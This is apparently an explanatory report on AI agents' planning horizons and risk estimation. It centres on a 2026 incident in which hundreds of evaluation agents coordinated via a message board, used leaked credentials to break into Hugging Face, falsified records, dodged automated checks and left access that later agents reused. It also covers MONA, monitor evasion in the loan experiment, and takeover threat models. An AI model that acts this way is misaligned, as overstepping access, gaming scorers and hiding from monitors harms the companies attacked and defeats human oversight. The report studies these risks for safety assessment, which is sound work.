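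On 9 July, the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records, and asked whether anyone could log in. The next day, another agent found working credentials that had leaked onto the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release data they should have protected, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join. By late afternoon, one of them was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from there to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Over 90% of the agents then active on the board joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all.

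Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were trying more to learn how the scorer worked than to find the answers. They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive it found. Early reports had assumed that the agents were after the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack mainly in those terms.

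| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and the first two motives overlap, but they require different amounts of planning. An agent stealing an answer only has to get in, copy it and submit it, whereas one that wants to study the scorer has to get in, learn how the scorer works, and then design and carry out a deception.

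The third row is the most relevant to power-seeking. About two-thirds of these agents showed interest in gaining generally useful infrastructure or credentials, though apparently for the sake of a test score.

Many of the agents could not explain how the attack would help. One of its main coordinators reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had budget to spare. The board's successor agent hoped more specifically that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs, but it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

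The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan accepted the veto. But when the investigators searched all the transcripts, they found at most six cases of an agent considering telling a human what was going on, and no agent told one.

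### How it ended, and what it left behind

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but they don't know. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of those agents assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, while another told the board that its login no longer worked.

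This does not show that the agents would accept being shut down. The coordinators seem to have had no warning, and so no chance to resist. The agents that Hugging Face locked out could carry on with other work. On the same day, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared software service.

For most of the incident, nobody was trying to stop them. An alert on 27 June had led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, but they decided they didn't need to end the evaluation. OpenAI took the software service offline after an outage in early July, then resumed testing on 7 July. It didn't notice another problem until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

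The agents therefore had little need for a long-term plan to stay hidden, and there is little sign that they had one. They rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people. They often reasoned about getting around automated checks, but the investigators call the examples they saw "fairly myopic" because the agents dealt with whatever was blocking their next move. The incident is strong evidence that such agents can do a lot of damage unobserved, but much weaker evidence about whether they could sustain a plan while people who knew about it tried to stop them.

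The agents left behind access that still worked after their runs ended, and later agents used it. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on another internal model found key material from the earlier break-ins in the shared software service. They used it to regain administrator access, and then took control of one of OpenAI's groups of machines. Nothing suggests that the earlier agents meant to help the later ones.

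### How far ahead they looked

From the accounts, we can roughly estimate how many steps ahead the agents looked at each stage and whether the benefit would come after their own runs ended.

| What the agents did | Immediate aim | Steps ahead | Benefit after the agent's own run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the board | Ideas for one task | One or two | No |
| Passed notes to a successor | Continue the research | One or two | Yes |
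| Tried to replace the targets | Make impossible tasks possible | About five | Sometimes, for other agents |
| Ran experiments that could end their own run | Learn about the scorer | Two or three | Yes, only other agents could use the results |
| Attacked Hugging Face | Information and access | Usually a few | Partly, by sharing what they found |

OpenAI withheld the agents' exact budgets, but many ran for several days. The agent that started the board was still working at least 18 hours after its first message. Its successor introduced itself on the morning of 9 July and was still assigning work on 11 July. The cheating research ran from 8 July until at least 13 July and outlasted some of the agents that contributed to it.

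The attempt to learn about the scorer shows how the work continued from one agent to the next.

1. On the morning of 9 July, an agent proposed leaving a small program running that would report to the board when the scorer started, after the agent itself had stopped.
2. Several agents that had nearly used up their budgets tried it. A few reports came back, enough to show that the idea could work.
3. The agent that had proposed it removed its own program just before submitting, because it thought the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.
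4. The successor revived the project and had other agents recruit volunteers with little time left.
5. On 11 July, a volunteer that had help from several other agents sent back part of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to improve their attempts.

No agent could have done this alone, however far ahead it planned, because it could not observe anything after its run ended. The board let the group keep information from one run to the next.

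The volunteers' motives are harder to interpret. Some wrote that helping the others would be altruistic. But many believed they had already seen their flag in a way that disqualified them, so they had little to lose. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then decided that its prospects might be close to worthless anyway. The model's training in teamwork may also have led it to treat other agents' requests as instructions.

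On any of these explanations, some of the agents acted to bring about results after their own episode had ended. Rohin Shah's argument that short training episodes tend to produce cheating for a score fits most of what happened, but it fits less well with agents damaging their own chances so that others could cheat later. Still, every result the agents mention was due within days, which is much sooner than the months or years of a long-term goal.

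### How many short steps can make a long attack

A group can complete a long attack even if no member plans it from start to finish. Suppose a break-in takes six steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of discovering how to do any given step. If the chances are independent, an agent working alone has a one-in-a-trillion chance of discovering all six. If 700 agents try every step and share what works, the group has a better than 99% chance.

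The calculation exaggerates the advantage, because copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. The agents must also recognize when a step is progress. They usually can in hacking, because getting a machine to run their commands is obvious progress. Hundreds of agents can therefore extend an attack one step at a time fairly easily, as they seem to have done at Hugging Face after the first one found a way in.

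But this kind of search can lead a group in the wrong direction, as it led the agent in the parcel example to the wrong harbour. At Hugging Face, the agents kept gaining access, which looked like progress, but they found nothing that would help them fool the scorer. Having more agents made the group much better at breaking in but no better at asking whether that would help.

The coordinators provided some of the missing foresight, though it is hard to say how much. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even with a very long run. They also say they cannot easily tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. An experiment could compare the same number of agents with and without a coordinator, but the incident included no such comparison.

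### What the logs show and what the investigators inferred

The messages are the strongest evidence. The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. To check whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and were able to find the agent behind 99 of them. The logs therefore establish reasonably well that the agents shared notes, assigned work and attacked Hugging Face.

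The count of about 1,200 agents comes largely from a text search for use of the board. The count of about 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgement of which transcripts showed participation in the attack, and the account of the agents' motives depends on such judgements even more. The times of individual actions are reconstructions. The explanation for the sudden stop on 12 July is a guess based on how many agents stopped at once.

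GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of this analysis. The investigators had little choice, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and they spent only six days at OpenAI. They checked what they could by hand and found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, the model reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but its report did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis.

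Their understanding also changed as OpenAI gave them more data. They began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by their second visit, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They discovered the falsified records only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. Assessors should remember that findings based on a small selection of logs may change with more data, especially a finding of no deception.

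The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from their report, though they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. The investigation is evidence of what these agents did and roughly how they explained it to themselves, but not of how other agents would behave with a different task or a better chance of gaining power.

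### A test gone wrong, or a step towards takeover

One reading of the incident is that training and testing failed. OpenAI calls it a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and names impossible tasks, a model that kept going for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. Its review of training also supports this reading. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a practice website, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

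Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent was working out what it could do, fairly cautiously, and "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI also tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ChatGPT harness with the instructions that customers' versions receive. The model presumably planned just as well in both settings, so this suggests that its behavior depended more on instructions and surroundings than on planning ability, as in the shutdown tests. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, however, and the original attack happened during internal testing, without those protections.

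This reading explains why the agents started cheating, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the full reports came out, argues that blaming the test setup misses the point. OpenAI had told the agents to solve a problem and presumably hadn't thought to forbid hacking another company, but misalignment means pursuing a goal in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the agents' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks.

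The argument about power doesn't require a system that wants power for its own sake, and the impossible tasks made more access seem useful. Customers also ask for impossible things, such as a refund the rules don't allow or a report based on data that nobody collected, so OpenAI can't solve the problem just by removing the broken tasks from one benchmark.

The circumstances were probably not so rare, either. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

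Cotra, speaking for herself and not the other investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. She judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. The earlier cases mostly involved single agents that edited a test or read a file they shouldn't have. This one involved large-scale cooperation, more ambitious goals that took longer to reach, and attempts to falsify evidence. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment.

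This estimate depends heavily on how one measures the distance. The incident was a huge advance if measured by the number of agents or their skill at hacking. The agents' goal horizon grew from the current task to, at least sometimes, results a few days later, but a takeover would probably need goals that reach more than a month ahead. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be secretive or to pursue a long-term strategy, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The agents had the technical skill to falsify records, but the incident does not show that they could have kept up a deception for months.

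Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, takes a position that fits the evidence better. According to the summary that accompanies his lectures of November 2026, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he called the harm from this and similar incidents very small in scale, but said that much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible harm.

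The agents' lack of ambition matters a lot if ambition is hard to acquire. It matters less if agents can acquire it the same way these agents came to cheat and then attack a company. They started by trying to solve a task, cheated because that seemed useful for solving it, and attacked the company because that seemed useful for cheating. An agent that expected its developers to shut down the board might likewise see them as an obstacle. Nobody knows whether these agents would have done so, because nobody threatened the board while the main coordinators were running.

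Some sceptics think the comparison with takeover is misguided. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk asked Kaplan, an AI researcher, why the incident didn't worry him more. Kaplan replied that existential risk from AI is made up and popular mainly because of science fiction, and he put it on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. Someone can agree with him about extinction and still think a company shouldn't run hundreds of agents like these without watching them.

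### Other incidents in 2026

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists several related cases. In May and June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki, using it to share answers and ways out of their restricted environments. This is evidence that the July message board was not a fluke. OpenAI has also confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service, though it says the agents involved carried out only "benign tasks".

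Incidents at other organisations happened without a swarm of this size. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had left a test environment and broken into real companies. It blamed a configuration mistake by an outside evaluator. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in its own cyber evaluation, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

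Anthropic found its three cases in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. AISI's 19 actions came from 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The two sets of runs were different, so the gap doesn't mean that the models AISI tested were thousands of times more dangerous. In many of the runs Anthropic reviewed, the model may have had no way to reach the outside world, while AISI's runs all came from one cyber evaluation. To compare the rates, an assessor would need to know how many runs in each set gave the model a real opportunity to do harm.

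The same problem affects counts of incidents across the industry. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted nearly 700 reported cases of AI systems misbehaving. Such a count includes only what someone noticed and chose to report, so it will probably miss behaviour that a system hid well and include many striking but harmless stories that people enjoyed sharing. If the number of users doubled and their agents behaved as before, the number of reports would probably rise.

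Reports can also be vague about what happened. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents. Most came with assurances that there had been no attack, and that an AI system had overloaded something or a rushed security fix had crashed it. To tell whether planning played a part, an assessor needs logs like those the investigators had for the Hugging Face attack. Some of those logs were false, and it took the investigators three visits to OpenAI to find that out.

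## Limiting how far ahead a system plans or is rewarded

OpenAI's agents had days for their hacking tasks, and those with larger budgets were more likely to join the attack on Hugging Face. An obvious response is to give agents less time. More generally, if the danger comes from long plans, developers should be able to reduce it by shortening a horizon. An assessor should ask whether they have done so, and for which horizon.

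Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to keep its books. The firm could stop every run after an hour. The agent's developer could train it so that only the current step affects its score. Or a government could ban systems that plan for a company's profits years from now.

Stopping runs early limits how much an agent can finish, but AI systems often work much faster than people, so an hour may be enough for a job that would take a person days. Stopping early also doesn't change the agent's goals. Developers can try to shorten the goal horizon itself by changing the training. A ban would prevent some systems from being built, but regulators would need to be able to recognise them.

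### How MONA works

The best-developed way of changing the training is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step cheating, in which an early step looks harmless but sets up an undeserved high score later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for its own reward, r₁, and for all the rewards that follow, discounted for delay:

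r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA gives the step credit for only two things:

r₁ + a₁

Here a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer, which can be a person or another AI model, must judge the step before seeing its results. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

Suppose an agent has to write a set of tests for a program and then write the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of the tests it passes. With invented numbers, the agent's choice might look like this:

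| What the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training adds the score for writing tests to the score for passing them, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step by itself, so thorough tests score higher as long as the overseer slightly prefers them. The overseer doesn't have to realise that trivial tests are part of a scheme.

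Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent optimising the MONA objective has no incentive, when choosing a step, to control any later reward. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step.

### What the experiments found

The first of their three experiments closely resembled the example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests and then code, and another model rated the tests. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, Gemini got lower scores in training but wrote better programs. The researchers had told Gemini to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at the task for training to improve it much.

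In another experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, one applicant had $355 a year left after expenses. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it was unfavorable and emphasized that she had very little to spare. The MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible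 without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers switched the applicant's nationality.

The remaining experiment used a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward the training took into account. Longer spans led the agent to block the camera. But when the overseer's judgements were made less accurate, the agent needed a longer span to do the task at all. Even with very poor judgements, there was an intermediate span at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

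These experiments show that the method works where researchers already know what the cheating looks like. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each and used a small model from 2024. An agent that takes thousands of steps on a real computer would be a much harder test.

There has been little follow-up to MONA. In the comments on the blog post *MONA* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), the team said that its core members had moved on to other work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the camera game. In the data that DeepMind had released, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples which behaviour was good. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the job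 properly in only 11.9% of games.

That result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails to push in one box has few chances to push in two. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he attributes its failures to too little training. The result does suggest that a good overseer may be hard to build, even for a toy game.

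### Where cheating can get back in

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using real results. In the invented example, an overseer might try to judge the tests more accurately by having a second model write the program and counting how many tests the program passes. Trivial tests would then get higher ratings, and the incentive to cheat would return. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same problem in the loan experiment when they based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy without the monitor detecting it.

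An overseer can cause the same problem just by predicting well. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, Filan (2025) described an AI system that proposes an unusual corporate structure. The problem arises if the overseer foresees that the structure will be profitable but not that the profits will come from something shady. If it foresees both, it will reject the plan, and if it can't foresee the profits, it has no reason to approve. Lindner agreed, but thought that a person thinking the plan through would be unlikely to foresee the profits without seeing where they came from. He accepted that a prediction market could do so, since some traders might know that a plan will be profitable without saying why.

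Filan also asked what would happen if the overseer rated trivial and thorough tests equally. MONA would then favor neither kind, and the outcome would depend on which kind the model tended to write anyway. Lindner replied that a bad plan will usually look at least a little odd to the overseer. But his team had not tried an overseer that rated only correctness, and he thought the rating model's slight preference for thorough tests probably explained their result.

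MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such tricks are easier to spot than schemes spread over many steps. This is reasonable if each step is small, but the harmful acts in the shutdown and blackmail tests took only one to three steps. If a developer counts an hour of work as one step, an agent could carry out all of those acts and more within it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that a step must be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm.

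### What it costs in performance

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognize. The usual example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

It is not known how much MONA would reduce performance in general. In the coding experiment it produced better programs, but the researchers had chosen tasks where cheating was possible and earned high reward, which favours their method. Filan suggested measuring the loss with Go. Someone could train a new player with MONA, using a program that plays like a strong amateur as the overseer, and see how far the new player surpasses the overseer.

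In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak, and trusted with too little important work, to need it. They preferred to monitor for cheating and correct it. That advice is now dated, since agents have broken into several real companies. They did make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them.

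It also gives a good reason not to train an agent against a monitor in the ordinary way. Suppose an agent that has to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches it. If training punishes the agent whenever the scanner flags it, the agent may learn to compress the harmful code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, because it doesn't make the step look any more useful to the overseer.

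### A ban on capable long-term planners

MONA relies on developers choosing to use it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a legal limit in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to control the resources needed to build them.

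The definition covers any algorithm designed to make plans and to choose the ones it expects to best advance a given goal over a long time. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a long period. In 2024, Cohen explained the reasoning to Kraus, who hosts a podcast on AI policy. People can withhold reward from such an agent, so if it were able to take control of its own reward, it would gain by doing so and by then preventing anyone from interfering. The chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent could always use more power to reduce it.

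Cohen and colleagues propose a ban because they doubt that testing would reveal the problem. A tester can't safely offer a very capable agent a real chance to escape, and the agent may recognise a fake one and behave well. Cohen warned that such tests could work for years and then fail with the first agent that recognised them as tests. The incidents of 2026 only partly support his warning. Tests have revealed much bad behaviour, some of it from models that believed they were in a test, but those models weren't trying to look safe.

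The definition has several problems. It doesn't specify how many days or years count as "long". It applies to what someone designed an algorithm to do, so it seems to miss a system that developed long-term goals by accident, which may be the more worrying case. It might also miss a model with short-term goals whose harness prompts it every morning for the next step of a ten-year plan. Yet it could cover a harmless system that plans a city's water supply. Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some safe systems, and that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he replies that nobody yet knows how to tell which ones are safe.

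In practice, most cases would depend on how "capable" is defined. Cohen suggested listing the abilities that would let an agent escape control and estimating the resources needed to produce them, perhaps as a number of computing operations used in training. He was unsure whether the exponent in that number should be in the twenties or the thirties, a difference that could span many orders of magnitude. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that rules should depend on how far an agent acts on its own rather than on the amount of computing power. Training compute is also a poor measure of what a harness adds to a model afterwards.

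Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects them to act about as competently as the people they imitate. In 2024, he described chatbots as hybrids that owed their strength mostly to imitation, with some rather weak reinforcement learning added. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so today's systems fit the exemption less well.

He told Kraus that academics who disagree with him mostly call the argument speculative or say they worry more about something else. Neither reply identifies a faulty step, though this is his own account of his critics. A stronger objection is that the argument assumes an agent that maximises reward, and training may not produce one. Cohen and colleagues could answer that a ban is meant for cases where nobody knows what training has produced.

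### How much useful work needs long-term goals

Any of these limits will be hard to maintain if the most valuable work requires long-term planning. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives this as a main reason to expect developers to build agentic planners. Many tasks people want done, such as running a company or a research project, involve choosing actions for their effects and adjusting them as events unfold. He adds that training a planner may be the easiest way to get a system to do such work, and that planning could emerge in sophisticated systems even if nobody aimed for it.

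His automated company splits a chief executive's work among several systems, which is one possible substitute. The company as a whole still plans, but people can read each plan as it passes from one system to the next, which gives them more chances to intervene. These checks also slow the work, and a company in a hurry may remove them.

In a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith points out that safety training can add to the commercial pressure to give systems long-term goals. For example, a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

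He nevertheless thinks that short-term systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. They could write papers that people and other AI systems review soon afterwards, run short experiments, find bugs in code, and attack other systems to test their security. The people in charge would have to take care of the long-term consequences.

Carlsmith also argues that systems with short-term goals can serve long-term ends. Suppose someone wants to earn a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and cares only about the rating it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step, the system's best strategy is to suggest good ones, and following them could lead to the billion dollars even though the system has no long-term goal. Lindner made a similar point when he told Filan that he often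 sees that a student's research proposal is excellent, although he would never have thought of it.

The argument depends on people being able to judge the steps. If they can't, Carlsmith expects them to get plans that look good but don't work, which would waste money but is much better than plans designed to take power. He lists other doubts. Some necessary work may be too hard to check, developers may be unable to control which goals a system ends up with, and someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Systems trained directly for long-term goals may also do better than short-term ones.

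Competition already pushes developers towards agents that work for days, like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face attack. Developers could in principle still reward each step of such a run separately, but they would have to pay for an overseer to judge every step, while a program can score the finished job almost for free.

Cohen has designed an agent that shows how much usefulness a strict limit could take away. It works in a sealed room with one person and tries to maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens. The episode ends when the person presses the button to leave, and only then can anything the agent said affect the outside world. It therefore has no incentive to influence anything beyond the room. Cohen thinks people could build this agent but admits that it would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy. It could not answer customers' emails, for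 example, because nothing it writes can leave the room during an episode.

### What a short horizon doesn't guarantee

Training an agent on hour-long episodes doesn't tell a developer how far ahead the agent's goals reach. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive to scheme but doesn't guarantee that a model won't. A model may already have long-term goals from earlier training, or training may happen to favour systems that have them. Such a model could then choose a single step that commits it to a course of action in later steps. Developers can also accidentally lengthen the horizon if they find tampering months later and train the agent on what they found.

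Keeping runs short doesn't contain an agent that can leave things behind, as the message board in the Hugging Face incident showed. An assessor who hears that every run ends after an hour should ask what persists after each run. Shared memory, scheduled programs, new accounts and messages to other agents can carry a plan forward. If the developer wipes these after each run, the limit is much more effective, but the agent also loses the notes that make it useful on long jobs.

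An assessor could check an agent's goal horizon directly by giving it a choice between a better score now and an advantage for a later run. For example, the agent might be able to skip part of its task to hide a password where its successor would find it. An agent that cares only about the current episode should ignore this option. If the agent takes it repeatedly, even when nobody has suggested it, its goals probably extend beyond the episode, however short its training episodes were.

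## Putting planning into a risk estimate for a deployed system

An assessor who has tested a system's planning, goals and access still has to combine the results into a risk estimate. Carlsmith's 2021 report is a useful model. It splits the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have the three properties from his argument: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

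| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Where planning comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Planning is part of the definition |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Depends mainly on how much planning and strategic awareness help with useful work |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Depends partly on what a system can do and how far ahead its goals reach |
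| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Short time horizons could limit the damage |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Little directly, since much depends on how people respond |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Not at all |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He cautions readers against giving the figures too much weight. His result ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

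Planning affects at least four of the six premises, so no single number in the table measures its contribution. If the incentives to build planners were certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Someone who thinks today's agents already meet the definition could set the first two premises to 100%, which would raise the total to 9.9% with the other figures unchanged.

Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, mostly because planning may be less useful than it seems, and collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. If premise 2 is false, his argument doesn't lead to catastrophe, even though AI would still be used throughout the economy. He would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, which could include power-seeking by non-APS systems. He leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people.

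The 5% is also an estimate for all AI systems over almost fifty years, so an assessor can't apply it to one agent at one company. If the whole risk came from 1,000 equally dangerous, independent deployments, each would carry a risk of about 0.005%. If nearly all of it came from a few systems with broad access inside AI companies, the risk from each of those would be far higher, and the risk from each of the others far lower.

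The outcome is different too. A hospital cares about losing its patient records for two days, which would be nowhere near Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

### A calculation with two routes

For a single system, the assessor can start with two routes to harm, one that needs a long plan and one that doesn't. Let p be the chance that the system carries out sustained covert planning, h₁ the chance that serious harm follows if it does, and h₀ the chance of serious harm if it doesn't. Then:

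risk = p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀

Suppose a hypothetical system has p = 5% and h₁ = 10%. If serious harm requires a long plan, h₀ is zero and the risk is 0.5%. But if systems without such a plan still cause serious harm 1% of the time, h₀ is 1%. This adds 0.95 percentage points and brings the risk to 1.45%, nearly three times as high, even though the system is no better at planning.

The next table shows how the total of 1.45% changes when one input changes.

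| Input | Total if the input is halved | Total if the input is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sustained covert planning (p) | 1.23% | 1.90% |
| Harm if it plans this way (h₁) | 1.20% | 1.95% |
| Harm if it does not (h₀) | 0.98% | 2.40% |

The chance of harm without a long plan (h₀) contributes most to the risk here because it applies to 95% of cases. Even proof that the system never plans covertly would lower the risk only to 1%. Harm with a long plan and harm without one contribute equally when h₀ is about 0.53%, and below that, harm with a long plan contributes more.

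Planning contributes more to the risk estimate as systems get better at it. With p at 50%, the total is 5.5%, of which 5 percentage points come from the planned route. An assessor should therefore expect different inputs to matter most in different generations of models.

How much planning matters to the estimate also depends on the harm. Few short routes lead to permanent control over humanity, so h₀ for that outcome might be 0.001% or less. If h₁ stayed at 10%, the planned route would account for nearly all of the risk. Two assessments of the same system can therefore both be right, even if one depends heavily on planning and the other mostly doesn't, because they consider different harms.

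### When the numbers depend on each other

The formula multiplies p by h₁, which is accurate only if the assessor's uncertainty about one is unrelated to their uncertainty about the other. The two are probably related, because a system that plans well enough to stay hidden is also more likely to succeed. Suppose the assessor considers two cases equally likely: p is 1% and h₁ is 2%, or p is 9% and h₁ is 18%. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 10%, gives a risk of 0.5% for the planned route, but averaging the risk across the two cases gives 0.82%.

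The routes can also overlap. A system that plans covertly might do harm by a short route too, such as using a password it finds in an open file. If the short route carries a 1% risk for every system, whether or not it plans, and the planned route carries an independent risk of about 0.5%, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 1.5%. If the planned harm happens only where the short one would happen too, perhaps because both depend on the same failed monitor, the chance is 1%. The difference is small for one system, but it affects what to fix first, because repairing a monitor that guards both routes lowers both risks.

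The difference is much larger with many systems. Suppose 100 companies each deploy a system with a 1.45% risk of serious harm. If the failures are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one company suffers serious harm. If the systems are copies with exactly the same fault, there is a 1.45% chance that they all fail, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is 1.45 in both cases, but people can usually recover from one failure at a time and might not recover from 100 at once. A regulator or the developer of the shared model needs to account for this, although an assessor working for one company can ignore it.

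### Means, motive and opportunity

In practice, assessors mostly rely on qualitative arguments. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is probably the most thorough example by an outside body. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed given the safeguards, which roughly correspond to means, motive and opportunity.

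On means, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. The agents did significantly worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure.

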